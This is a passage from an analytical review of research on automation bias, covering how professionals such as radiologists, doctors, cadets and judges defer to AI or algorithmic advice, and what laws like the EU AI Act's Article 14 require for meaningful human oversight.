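The two groups also took part three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay does not matter, because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. The first point is fair, but the delay makes it harder to attribute the groups' different results to the academy's training. The cadets scored higher on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25), probably in part because they were surveyed later. The groups also differed in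 nationality and sex, with men making up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the different results.

One result suggests that the cadets used information about the adviser sensibly. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. They changed them about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). Among the young members of the public, neither distinction had a significant effect. The "tested" advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others, so the cadets' response was sensible only given what they had been told.

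Horowitz and Kahn found that people who scored highest on knowledge of AI came closest to relying on it appropriately, but this may be weak evidence about real expertise. Only 25 of their 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so a high score mostly reflected having used AI or heard about it.

### Experts who make too little use of good advice

The clearest evidence of under-use comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average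 judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet on average the radiologists did no better with its estimates than without them. The estimates did influence them, reducing the distance between their answers and the AI's by 18%. But the estimates improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, made the radiologists more accurate.

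Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of disease:

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × log-odds from own reading + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times as likely its estimate is with the disease as without it. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI's estimate is six times as likely with the disease as without it. If the two judgements are independent, both weights should be 1 and the probability should rise to 60%. With the weights above, it rises only to 32%.

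The two judgements are not usually independent, however, because both are based on the same X-ray. A shadow that worries the radiologist may also have raised the AI's estimate, so the estimate adds less information than it seems to. The radiologists appeared to treat it as entirely new evidence. They gave it too little weight in general, but also counted part of it twice. If they had only given it too little weight, the AI would still have helped them a little. The double counting explains how good advice could make some of their judgements worse.

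Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. That conclusion assumes the five specialists were right, although they could share a mistake, and it depends on how these radiologists used this system. About 48% of them improved with the AI, so the average doesn't describe everyone.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found a similar reluctance among 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors read descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection and judged each case before and after receiving a test result. Some results supposedly came from an AI and others from an equally accurate dipstick, a common urine test. The doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

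This comparison isolates the source of the advice well, but it doesn't show whether the doctors gave too little weight to the AI, too much to the dipstick, or both. Those who did use the AI also wrongly treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, and they double-counted evidence when they saw the AI's result alongside another that added nothing new. In this experiment, the AI result led to more antibiotic prescriptions, so even sceptical doctors can use advice badly.

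Soldiers can also be reluctant to rely on AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI aid used to select targets. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre also found that people in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force may not take an AI aid's data into account.

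A soldier who refuses to strike is not necessarily under-using good advice, since he or she may believe the AI has identified the target correctly and still think the strike would kill too many civilians. An explanation that makes soldiers more willing to follow recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound.

### Experience, time, checking and the order of answering

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing their headline figures can be misleading. The table shows two of these differences, and the result, for each experiment that included wrong advice.

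| Experiment | Own answer before the advice? | Means of checking | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Not required | Other diagnostic resources | First choice right in about 62% of flawed cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | The mammogram | Rating correct in 20% to 46% of cases |
| Goulas and colleagues | No | A list of correct and incorrect answers | Scores 1.4 to 1.9 points out, on average |
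| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes, at least two weeks earlier | The tissue image | 38 right judgements lost in 560 aided estimates |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, just before | A guide to aircraft shapes | 8% of cadets' and 18% of the public's answers changed to the wrong one |

Professional experience has the most consistent effect on deference. More experienced radiologists and readers of aneurysm scans followed wrong advice less often, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. The pathologists' reliance, measured on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15.

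Relying less on AI advice helps only when the advice is wrong, and a sceptical expert can also reject good advice. A later analysis of the data from Agarwal and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI. In another analysis, radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong can better choose when to defer.

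Knowing about AI seems to protect people less than knowing the task. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still followed some of the planted errors. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who described themselves as good with technology, but had no significant effect on the others. The difference between the two groups is uncertain, so it doesn't show that technical confidence makes people worse at catching errors, but it gives schools little reason to leave the checking to the teachers most confident with technology.

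Time pressure appears to increase reliance on advice. With the ten-second countdown, pathologists gave more weight to the AI's estimate (0.48, up from 0.41) and less to their own (0.50, down from 0.57). There were 19 harmful changes in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown (by 28 percentage points) than without it (by 19). With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown also differs from ordinary pressure in a laboratory, where a pathologist can take longer over a hard sample but has many more waiting.

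Making a check easy does not ensure that people do it. The teachers only had to count the correct answers, with no time limit, yet many gave an unfair score. The cadets had a few seconds to compare an aircraft with a guide and were seldom misled. They had to identify the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas the teachers started with a score that someone else had given. This contrast suggests that people also need a reason to check. It does not show that easy checks are useless, because the two groups had different tasks and the researchers measured their errors differently.

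People who answer first might therefore be harder to mislead. The figures in the table fit this idea, since wrong advice seems to have misled people most in the mammography experiment, where radiologists saw the suggestion as they formed their judgement. But Dratsch and colleagues had also built up trust with ten correct suggestions in a row, while the cadets had no such history with their adviser. Either difference could explain the result. The Dutch police officers who chose where to intercept a suspect trusted advice less when it contradicted their own view, even without recording an answer first, so an unrecorded view may have some of the same effect.

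Agarwal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the effect of answering before seeing the AI's advice. In one of several versions of their experiment, 35 radiologists assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. In another, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. The researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses. Answering first may make people stick to their own view. The Danish doctors all answered before they saw the AI's result, and a third of them largely ignored the AI.

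## Whether findings about older automation hold for AI systems

Most of the detailed findings about checking and attention come from cockpit computers, gauges and simple cues, which had little in common with a modern AI model on the inside. People who apply these findings to AI rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. People defer to an aid because of how its output looks to them: how reliable it has been, how prominent it is and how much effort it takes to check.
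2. AI aids share these features.
3. Findings about deference to older aids therefore carry over to AI aids.

There is some reason to think findings about older automation hold for AI systems. A nurse who hears an alarm can't tell whether a fixed rule or a trained model set it off, so the difference probably doesn't affect what the nurse does next. But this conclusion follows only if reliability, prominence and effort are the main causes of deference. If people also respond to what they believe about the source, or if AI aids have other features that matter, older experiments may predict the direction of an effect but not its size.

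### Track record and source

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, mainly varied an aid's track record. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system detected a constant share of the malfunctions for some people, either low or high, and a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those with the alternating one.

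This supports the idea that deference depends on how users have seen an aid behave. However, when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people noticed them very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability. The result therefore applies most directly to AI users who are busy with something else, such as a surgeon who is cutting while software monitors for bleeding.

Researchers have tested whether people's beliefs about the source of advice affect how much they follow it, by giving them identical advice under different labels. In one of several experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the same nearly perfect advice and could then revise their guess. They moved 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people.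 When 403 others chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement.

The same researchers found that 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. On three forecasts, the professionals who received the algorithm's advice were less accurate than laypeople who received it. Three forecasts are weak evidence that the professionals should have given the advice more weight, and on one of them the advice was a 12% chance of an event that then happened.

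*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is the closest medical equivalent. In that study, 265 doctors reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label. The label had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy under both labels, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the less specialised doctors misdiagnosed both cases in which the advice was wrong.

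The table sets these results beside the label experiments with faces, school exercises and urine tests.

| People and task | Effect of the label on their decisions |
|---|---|
| Laypeople guessing a weight (Logg and colleagues) | Moved further toward an algorithm's advice (45% against 30%) |
| Security professionals making forecasts (Logg and colleagues) | Gave little weight to advice from either source |
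| Doctors reading X-rays (Gaube and colleagues) | No significant difference in accuracy |
| Volunteers comparing faces (Howard and colleagues) | Same influence from a computer and a person |
| Teachers marking exercises (Goulas and colleagues) | Larger errors with an AI's harsh score, no clear difference with a lenient one |
| Family doctors reading test results (Huang and colleagues) | Responded 41% less to an AI than to an equally accurate dipstick |

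These findings show no consistent direction, but studies that ask for opinions lean against AI. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective when they knew its source. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, they rated medical advice as less reliable when they thought an AI had written it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 such comparisons from two decades of consumer research and found a small average aversion to AI, which varied with the wording of the label and the kind of task. These opinions may be weak evidence of how people act on the advice, because the radiologists in Gaube's study rated the AI's advice lower and were still misled by it.

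In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice somewhat more credible when it was labelled as coming from a nurse rather than an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than the label. Similarly, the Dutch police officers trusted recommendations more when they matched their own view.

The stated source of advice does affect how people respond, though seldom enough to stop them deferring. This supports applying findings about older automation to AI systems. The major limitation is that experiments that change only the label give both groups the same advice, and so the same mistakes. They can't show what happens when an AI makes different mistakes from a person or a gauge, or presents them differently.

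### Six ways in which AI aids differ

**Higher accuracy** should increase deference, since people who rarely see an aid fail have less reason to check it. Older automation provides direct evidence of this, as the more reliable cue caused more tunnelling in the drone pilots. The nearest evidence for AI comes from chess. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players, 36 of them titled, play some games with a program that revealed the best move at critical moments. The players chose better moves with the advice and worse ones straight afterwards without it. When the program only flagged a moment as critical, their later moves improved.

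The experiment shows that even excellent advice can have a drawback, and that a recommendation can be worse than a cue in this respect, though both were better than no help. It compared two kinds of help rather than two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't show that better advice makes people more dependent.

**Errors that are hard to predict** could make people defer to AI systems either more or less than to older automation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows mathematically that high average accuracy may be of little use to people who can't tell where a system is reliable, because they don't know which answers to check. *Cognitive Dark Matter*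 (2026) argues that people misjudge where an AI is reliable because they expect its abilities to go together as a person's do. They might assume, for example, that a system that can read a difficult scan can also count the ribs on it.

On this reasoning, jagged errors should produce more commission errors. But a ridiculous mistake might also make people less willing to use an aid that is usually right. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) cites earlier work in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who had made the same mistake. In an investment experiment, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people at first took advice from a human and an algorithm about equally often. By the seventh day they were taking the algorithm's advice more often, by about 16 percentage points, but that lead disappeared after a single failure.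 Any answer about which tendency is stronger with a jagged system is conjecture. The 1993 flight simulation doesn't settle the question, because reliability there changed every ten minutes, which people could notice, while a jagged system's reliability changes from one question to the next.

The most direct evidence concerns **fluent explanations**, and it is less one-sided than some of the papers suggest. Older aids seldom gave reasons for their output, but language models readily do, whether or not the output is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted which students would pass a course or who earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in one of three styles. A neutrally worded explanation made people follow the model more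 often without making them more accurate. Much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the model was wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Their effect was not detectably different when the advice was wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on science problems that were too hard for them to solve, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. They conclude that ordinary explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are more favorable to explanations than that. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy they report.

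| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 61% | 53% |
| Solution and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Solution and the model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |

Acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 percentage points, and acceptance of wrong ones rose by at most five. With 25 people in each group, the smaller rises could easily be due to chance.

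*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides a clear counterexample. People answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only the model's answers and 72.5% when they also saw its explanations. Even with explanations, they caught fewer than half of the model's errors, so they must have accepted at least 87% of its right answers. Perhaps the explanations helped because everything needed to check them was on the page. If so, fluent explanations are most dangerous when the user can't check them, for example when they concern an unfamiliar drug or a face the police officer has never seen.

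A related problem is **opaque confidence**. A language model can word a guess as confidently as a certainty, whereas a gauge gives a reading without any such wording. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that people relied less on answers in which the model expressed doubt in the first person. These findings are direct evidence that people respond to how sure an answer sounds, which is harmful whenever that is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

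Conversation might reduce deference, since a doctor who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis can ask what else would explain the symptoms. It might also increase deference if the chatbot defends a mistake convincingly. The evidence covers only parts of this question, and the overall effect is conjecture. *Is That Clear?* also describes experiments in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, so users may not question the answers they get. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people notice inconsistent answers from a model more readily than incorrect ones. Users could therefore miss a mistake if the chatbot repeats it when challenged.

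**Software updates** could make a user's experience with an AI system out of date. A cockpit alarm may follow one rule for decades, so a pilot's knowledge of when it misfires stays useful. A radiologist who has learned that an AI overlooks small fractures may keep double-checking for them after an update has fixed the fault, and miss errors that the update made more common. Frequent changes might also keep people alert, as alternating reliability did in the flight simulation, but only if people notice the changes, and both effects are conjecture.

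New versions also cause problems for researchers. By the time Marusich's group finished collecting data, newer models had come out. The group generated explanations with some of them and found the text similar, so they reasonably expected people to respond much as before, but this has not been tested.

### The objection that a better judge deserves deference

If findings about older automation hold for AI systems, we should expect people to defer to AI. One might reply that they should, because it is sensible to defer to a better judge, and that calling this bias unfairly judges AI by the shortcomings of much less capable cockpit aids from the 1990s.

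Suppose an AI is right in 98 of 100 cases. Its user reviews every answer, catches one of the two errors, and wrongly overrides three right answers. Together they score

98 + 1 − 3 = 96.

Suppose a system answers 98 of 100 cases correctly, and its user catches one of the two errors but wrongly overrides 3% of the right answers, or about three. The pair gets fewer answers right than the system would alone, even though the user's performance is impressive. To break even, the user could wrongly override only one right answer.

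The same user would improve on a weaker AI's score. If the AI were right in 80 of 100 cases, catching half of its 20 errors would gain 10, and overriding 3% of its right answers would lose about 2.4, for a score of nearly 88. As an AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to override by mistake, so a user whose skill stays the same eventually lowers the score.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Differences are given as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, plausible range −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the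 AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the contrast. The AI was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their harmful overrides outnumbered their helpful ones by four in every 100 cases. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so their helpful overrides outnumbered their harmful ones by 17 in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The figures are consistent with this, but the researchers did not test it directly.

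Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative, so its sequel is a rare direct test of whether the findings carry over to generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35, plausible range −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on only 171 results because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. Those who did may also have chosen unusual tasks. Even so, the same shortfall appeared in two nearly separate sets of studies on different technology.

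People working with an AI do not always do worse than the AI alone. People who answered LSAT questions with a model's explanations scored more than 12 percentage points higher than the model. When people do fall short of a stronger AI, this is mainly evidence that they relied on it too little, whereas the older literature warned about relying too much. A hospital that responded to that literature by urging doctors to be more sceptical of an excellent system could make their decisions worse.

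The objection is right that deference can be the best policy, but the calculation above counts all mistakes equally. If the error the user caught would have done more than three times as much harm as each wrong override, the user and AI together do less harm than the AI alone, despite scoring lower. An AI with an average accuracy of 98% can also be wrong most of the time in some group of cases, and a user who knows about that group has good reason to check those cases and leave the others alone. The objection concerns only whether people should defer, so it doesn't affect the prediction that they will.

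### Wrong advice, silence and the rest of the scene

The evidence that older findings hold for AI is strongest for commission errors, largely because studies have now tested for these errors directly. Doctors, pathologists and cadets have followed wrong advice that came from an AI or was labelled as coming from one. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that separated right from wrong AI advice, and wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance. Experts were less susceptible, as they were with older aids. However, error rates from older studies don't carry over to AI. For example, the share of pilots who shut down the wrong engine in the 1992 simulation doesn't predict how many radiologists will accept a false mark.

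For omission errors, the support is moderate and more indirect. When an aid fails to flag something, its user sees the same thing whatever technology is inside it. Steady reliability also makes people worse at noticing misses, and this effect ought to be stronger with a system that misses less. But the experiments with AI advice on diagnoses, tumour cells and aircraft tested wrong answers rather than silence, so the evidence still comes mainly from studies using gauges and flight simulators. Chatbots may also produce a kind of omission that those experiments never included, such as a well-written list of five possible diagnoses that leaves out the right one. A nurse can at least remember that a silent alarm proves little, but the list doesn't look like silence, so its reader may not think to check for what is missing.

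Failure to notice the surroundings needs separate treatment because it depends on where people direct their attention rather than whether they believe the aid. The experiments with surgeons give good grounds to expect the same effect from machine-learned outlines that look and move like the ones tested, though the doubts about its size remain. The evidence is weaker for graphics that behave differently. Machine-learned zones can lag, flicker or change shape as the picture changes. This might hold attention more than a steady outline does, as the soldiers' moving threat estimate may have done, or it might annoy surgeons into switching the zones off. The overlay experiments offer little guidance about written advice on a separate screen, because reading it takes the user's eyes off the scene altogether.

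## What it takes for the human to remain the effective decision-maker

If people defer to AI systems much as they deferred to older aids, the professional who signs off a decision may not be the one who makes it. The effective decision-maker is the person whose judgement affects the outcome. A professional who defers to an aid can lose that role and keep only the formal authority to approve decisions, even if no rule or job title changes.

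Keeping a human as the effective decision-maker is a separate goal from making good decisions, as two military cases show. Jovchevski and colleagues recount how, during the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system classified a British and an American aircraft as threats. Its operators accepted the classification even though they had noticed that some of the displays were wrong, and three aircrew died. The operators had formal authority, but the system's mistake determined the outcome. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. In that case the crew were the effective decision-makers, even though their decision was wrong.

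### Five conditions and three hard cases

A professional who works with an aid plausibly needs five things to remain the effective decision-maker:

1. information that the aid did not supply
2. time to use it
3. the competence to judge it
4. freedom to disagree with the aid without a penalty
5. an outcome that varies with their judgement

The fifth nearly restates the definition, and the other four usually make it possible. The first is slightly too strict, because a pathologist who looks at the same tissue image as the software has no extra information but can still read the image independently. The person needs a view of the case that does not start from the aid's output.

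People can also meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. They also describe NarxCare, a system that advises US doctors on prescribing. Doctors who depart from its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licence, so they may follow advice they know is wrong. Staff face a milder penalty when they must write a long justification for disagreeing with an aid but none for agreeing.

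Suppose two surgeons have each used an overlay in 500 operations and followed it every time, and it was always right. One studied the tissue each time and would have stopped if the outline had been wrong, while the other followed the outline without looking. Neither surgeon's judgement has ever changed an outcome, so on a literal reading of the fifth condition the overlay made every decision for both of them. The condition should therefore require that the outcome *would* vary with the person's judgement, whether or not it ever has. You couldn't distinguish the two surgeons from records of real operations, but you could by testing them in a simulator with a misplaced outline.

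The case is harder when an officer's glasses mark a man as wanted and armed and the officer has two seconds to act. That is too little time to compare the man's face with a photograph, so whoever set the software's threshold has in effect decided whether he counts as the wanted man. But it may be enough time to see that he is holding a phone. Whether the officer has enough time thus depends on what needs checking, and the officer can be the effective decision-maker on one question but not another. The officer may also have decided before the shift never to draw a weapon solely because the glasses flagged someone. That earlier decision would change the outcome even though there is no time to think in the moment.

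Suppose an aid is right in 90 of every 100 cases, and a reviewer overrides 20 of its 100 recommendations at random. On average, the reviewer undoes 18 right answers and corrects 2 wrong ones, which leaves 74 right (90 − 18 + 2). The reviewer changes the outcomes without making any judgement about the cases. To count as the decision-maker, a person has to respond to something in the case. The *Vincennes* crew made a judgement, though a bad one, because they responded to what they thought was happening.

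### What to compare instead of counting overrides

The override rate is one minus the agreement rate, so it is an equally poor measure of vigilance. An inspector who looked only at override rates would think the random reviewer was vigilant and the careful surgeon was accepting recommendations without checking them.

A better test compares three sets of decisions on similar cases: those the person makes alone, those the person makes with the aid, and those the aid would make by itself. Comparing the first two shows what the aid changed, and comparing the last two shows what the person changed. The person has added nothing if the aided decisions match the aid's own output case by case, including where the aid is wrong, and the aid has added nothing if they match what the person would have decided alone. Researchers can then check whether each change was an improvement, since people can overrule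 a better system and do worse than it would have done by itself.

### Judges and risk scores in Dane County

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, made this comparison possible with real decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or require a deposit first (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age, charges and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The system is a fixed points system that anyone could work out by hand, though the papers about the experiment call it AI.

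*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit. Otherwise, the judge decided without them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or time in the area. The judge therefore had plenty of information that was not reflected in the scores.

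*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of the final number. The table compares these cases with a similar experiment in four Utah counties, for which *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 9,855 cases. The percentages are calculated from the figures in the two papers.

| | Dane County, scores hidden | Dane County, scores shown | Utah, scores hidden | Utah, scores shown |
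|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge did not allow release without bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Formula advised against release without bail | 36% | 35% | 34% | 36% |

When judges saw the scores, they went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and just over half in Utah. Most of that disagreement existed before anyone saw a score, and showing the scores raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places, so the higher override rate in Utah doesn't mean its judges were twice as independent. In Dane County, the share of people who had to post bail hardly changed, so the scores mainly changed who had to post it. In Utah, the judges were much harsher than the formula, and the scores made them somewhat more lenient.

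It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better. A court never learns how someone who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so it can't directly count unnecessary bail orders. Random assignment offers a way round this. Because the two groups of cases are alike, the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both. If judges with the scores give signature bonds to more of those people, they must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer:

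change in unnecessary bail = −(change in the share given a signature bond who stayed out of trouble)

In the early data that Imai and colleagues published, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge did not see the scores, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge saw them. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points. The share who received a signature bond and committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these changes would cut the judge's errors by about 1.7 points, which chance could easily produce. With slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They also did not find that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to override.

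Nobody in the experiment followed the formula automatically, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have done alone. Even so, the formula would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge, and it might not have prevented more misconduct. On missed court dates, the judge was the better choice for anyone who thinks an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the formula, though this is weak evidence about current models.

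The judge was therefore the effective decision-maker in Dane County, at least on bail. Some people were spared unnecessary bail because the judge decided differently from the formula, and the formula did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show that the scores did shift decisions, most visibly for people at higher risk. Among those with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% received a signature bond when the scores were shown and 58% when they were hidden. Prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the scores too, so part of this shift may have come from their arguments. But 28% of people committed a new crime with the scores shown and 27% with them hidden, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

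Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have predicted behaviour poorly, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If that share also held for people with a score of 5, moving 13% of them from signature bonds to bail would reduce misconduct by only about 0.65 percentage points (0.13 × 0.05), which is too little to notice.

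So the fifth condition has to specify the outcome. A judge can decide whether a person must post bail, but may have almost no influence over whether that person commits another crime. Improving the scores, or the judge's use of them, would not change that.

Imai and colleagues also found that the more harm one attributes to bail itself, the stronger the case for the Utah decisions made with the scores. Comparing the three sets of decisions can therefore show whose judgement changed the outcome, but people with different values may still disagree about whether it changed for the better.

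### Laws that require a human in the loop

Many laws assume that a human with the final say will catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. For example, Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green argues that these policies have two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably provide this oversight, and by relying on it, the policies legitimise bad systems. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who approved the decision.

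Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify their use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Without that evidence, the agency should not use the algorithm, even with a human in charge. Green also opposes letting algorithms make government decisions alone.

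One reply is that Green expects too much of human oversight. A reviewer who catches half of an algorithm's errors is unreliable, but the people whose cases are corrected are better off than they would be without a reviewer. In Dane County, the judge imposed less unnecessary bail than the formula would have alone, which counts against a sweeping claim that people can't oversee algorithms. But Green's test is whether the algorithm improves human decisions, and the judge did about as well without the formula. By that test, Dane County had no good reason to use it.

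A named official who can reopen a case also benefits people by giving them someone to question and appeal to, even if that official misses most errors. If the official only passes on a result, the arrangement looks more like the problem Green describes, in which a clerk answers for a vendor's decision.

A more serious objection to Green's remedy is that public approval can legitimise a bad system just as a human signature can, especially if few people read the agency's report. Most of the protection would then have to come from the required evidence, which is slow to produce. The Dane County experiment began in 2017, and its final results came out in January 2024. Requiring evidence of that quality would have kept out a formula that turned out to be useless, but it would also delay a useful one by the same amount of time.

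The European Union's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises, though with more detail than most. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, defined as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

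The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as live facial recognition. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to police or border forces where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not cover an officer who receives an alert on patrol.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* report that the new deadline is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include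 many in policing and the courts. The deadline for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates is 2 August 2028.

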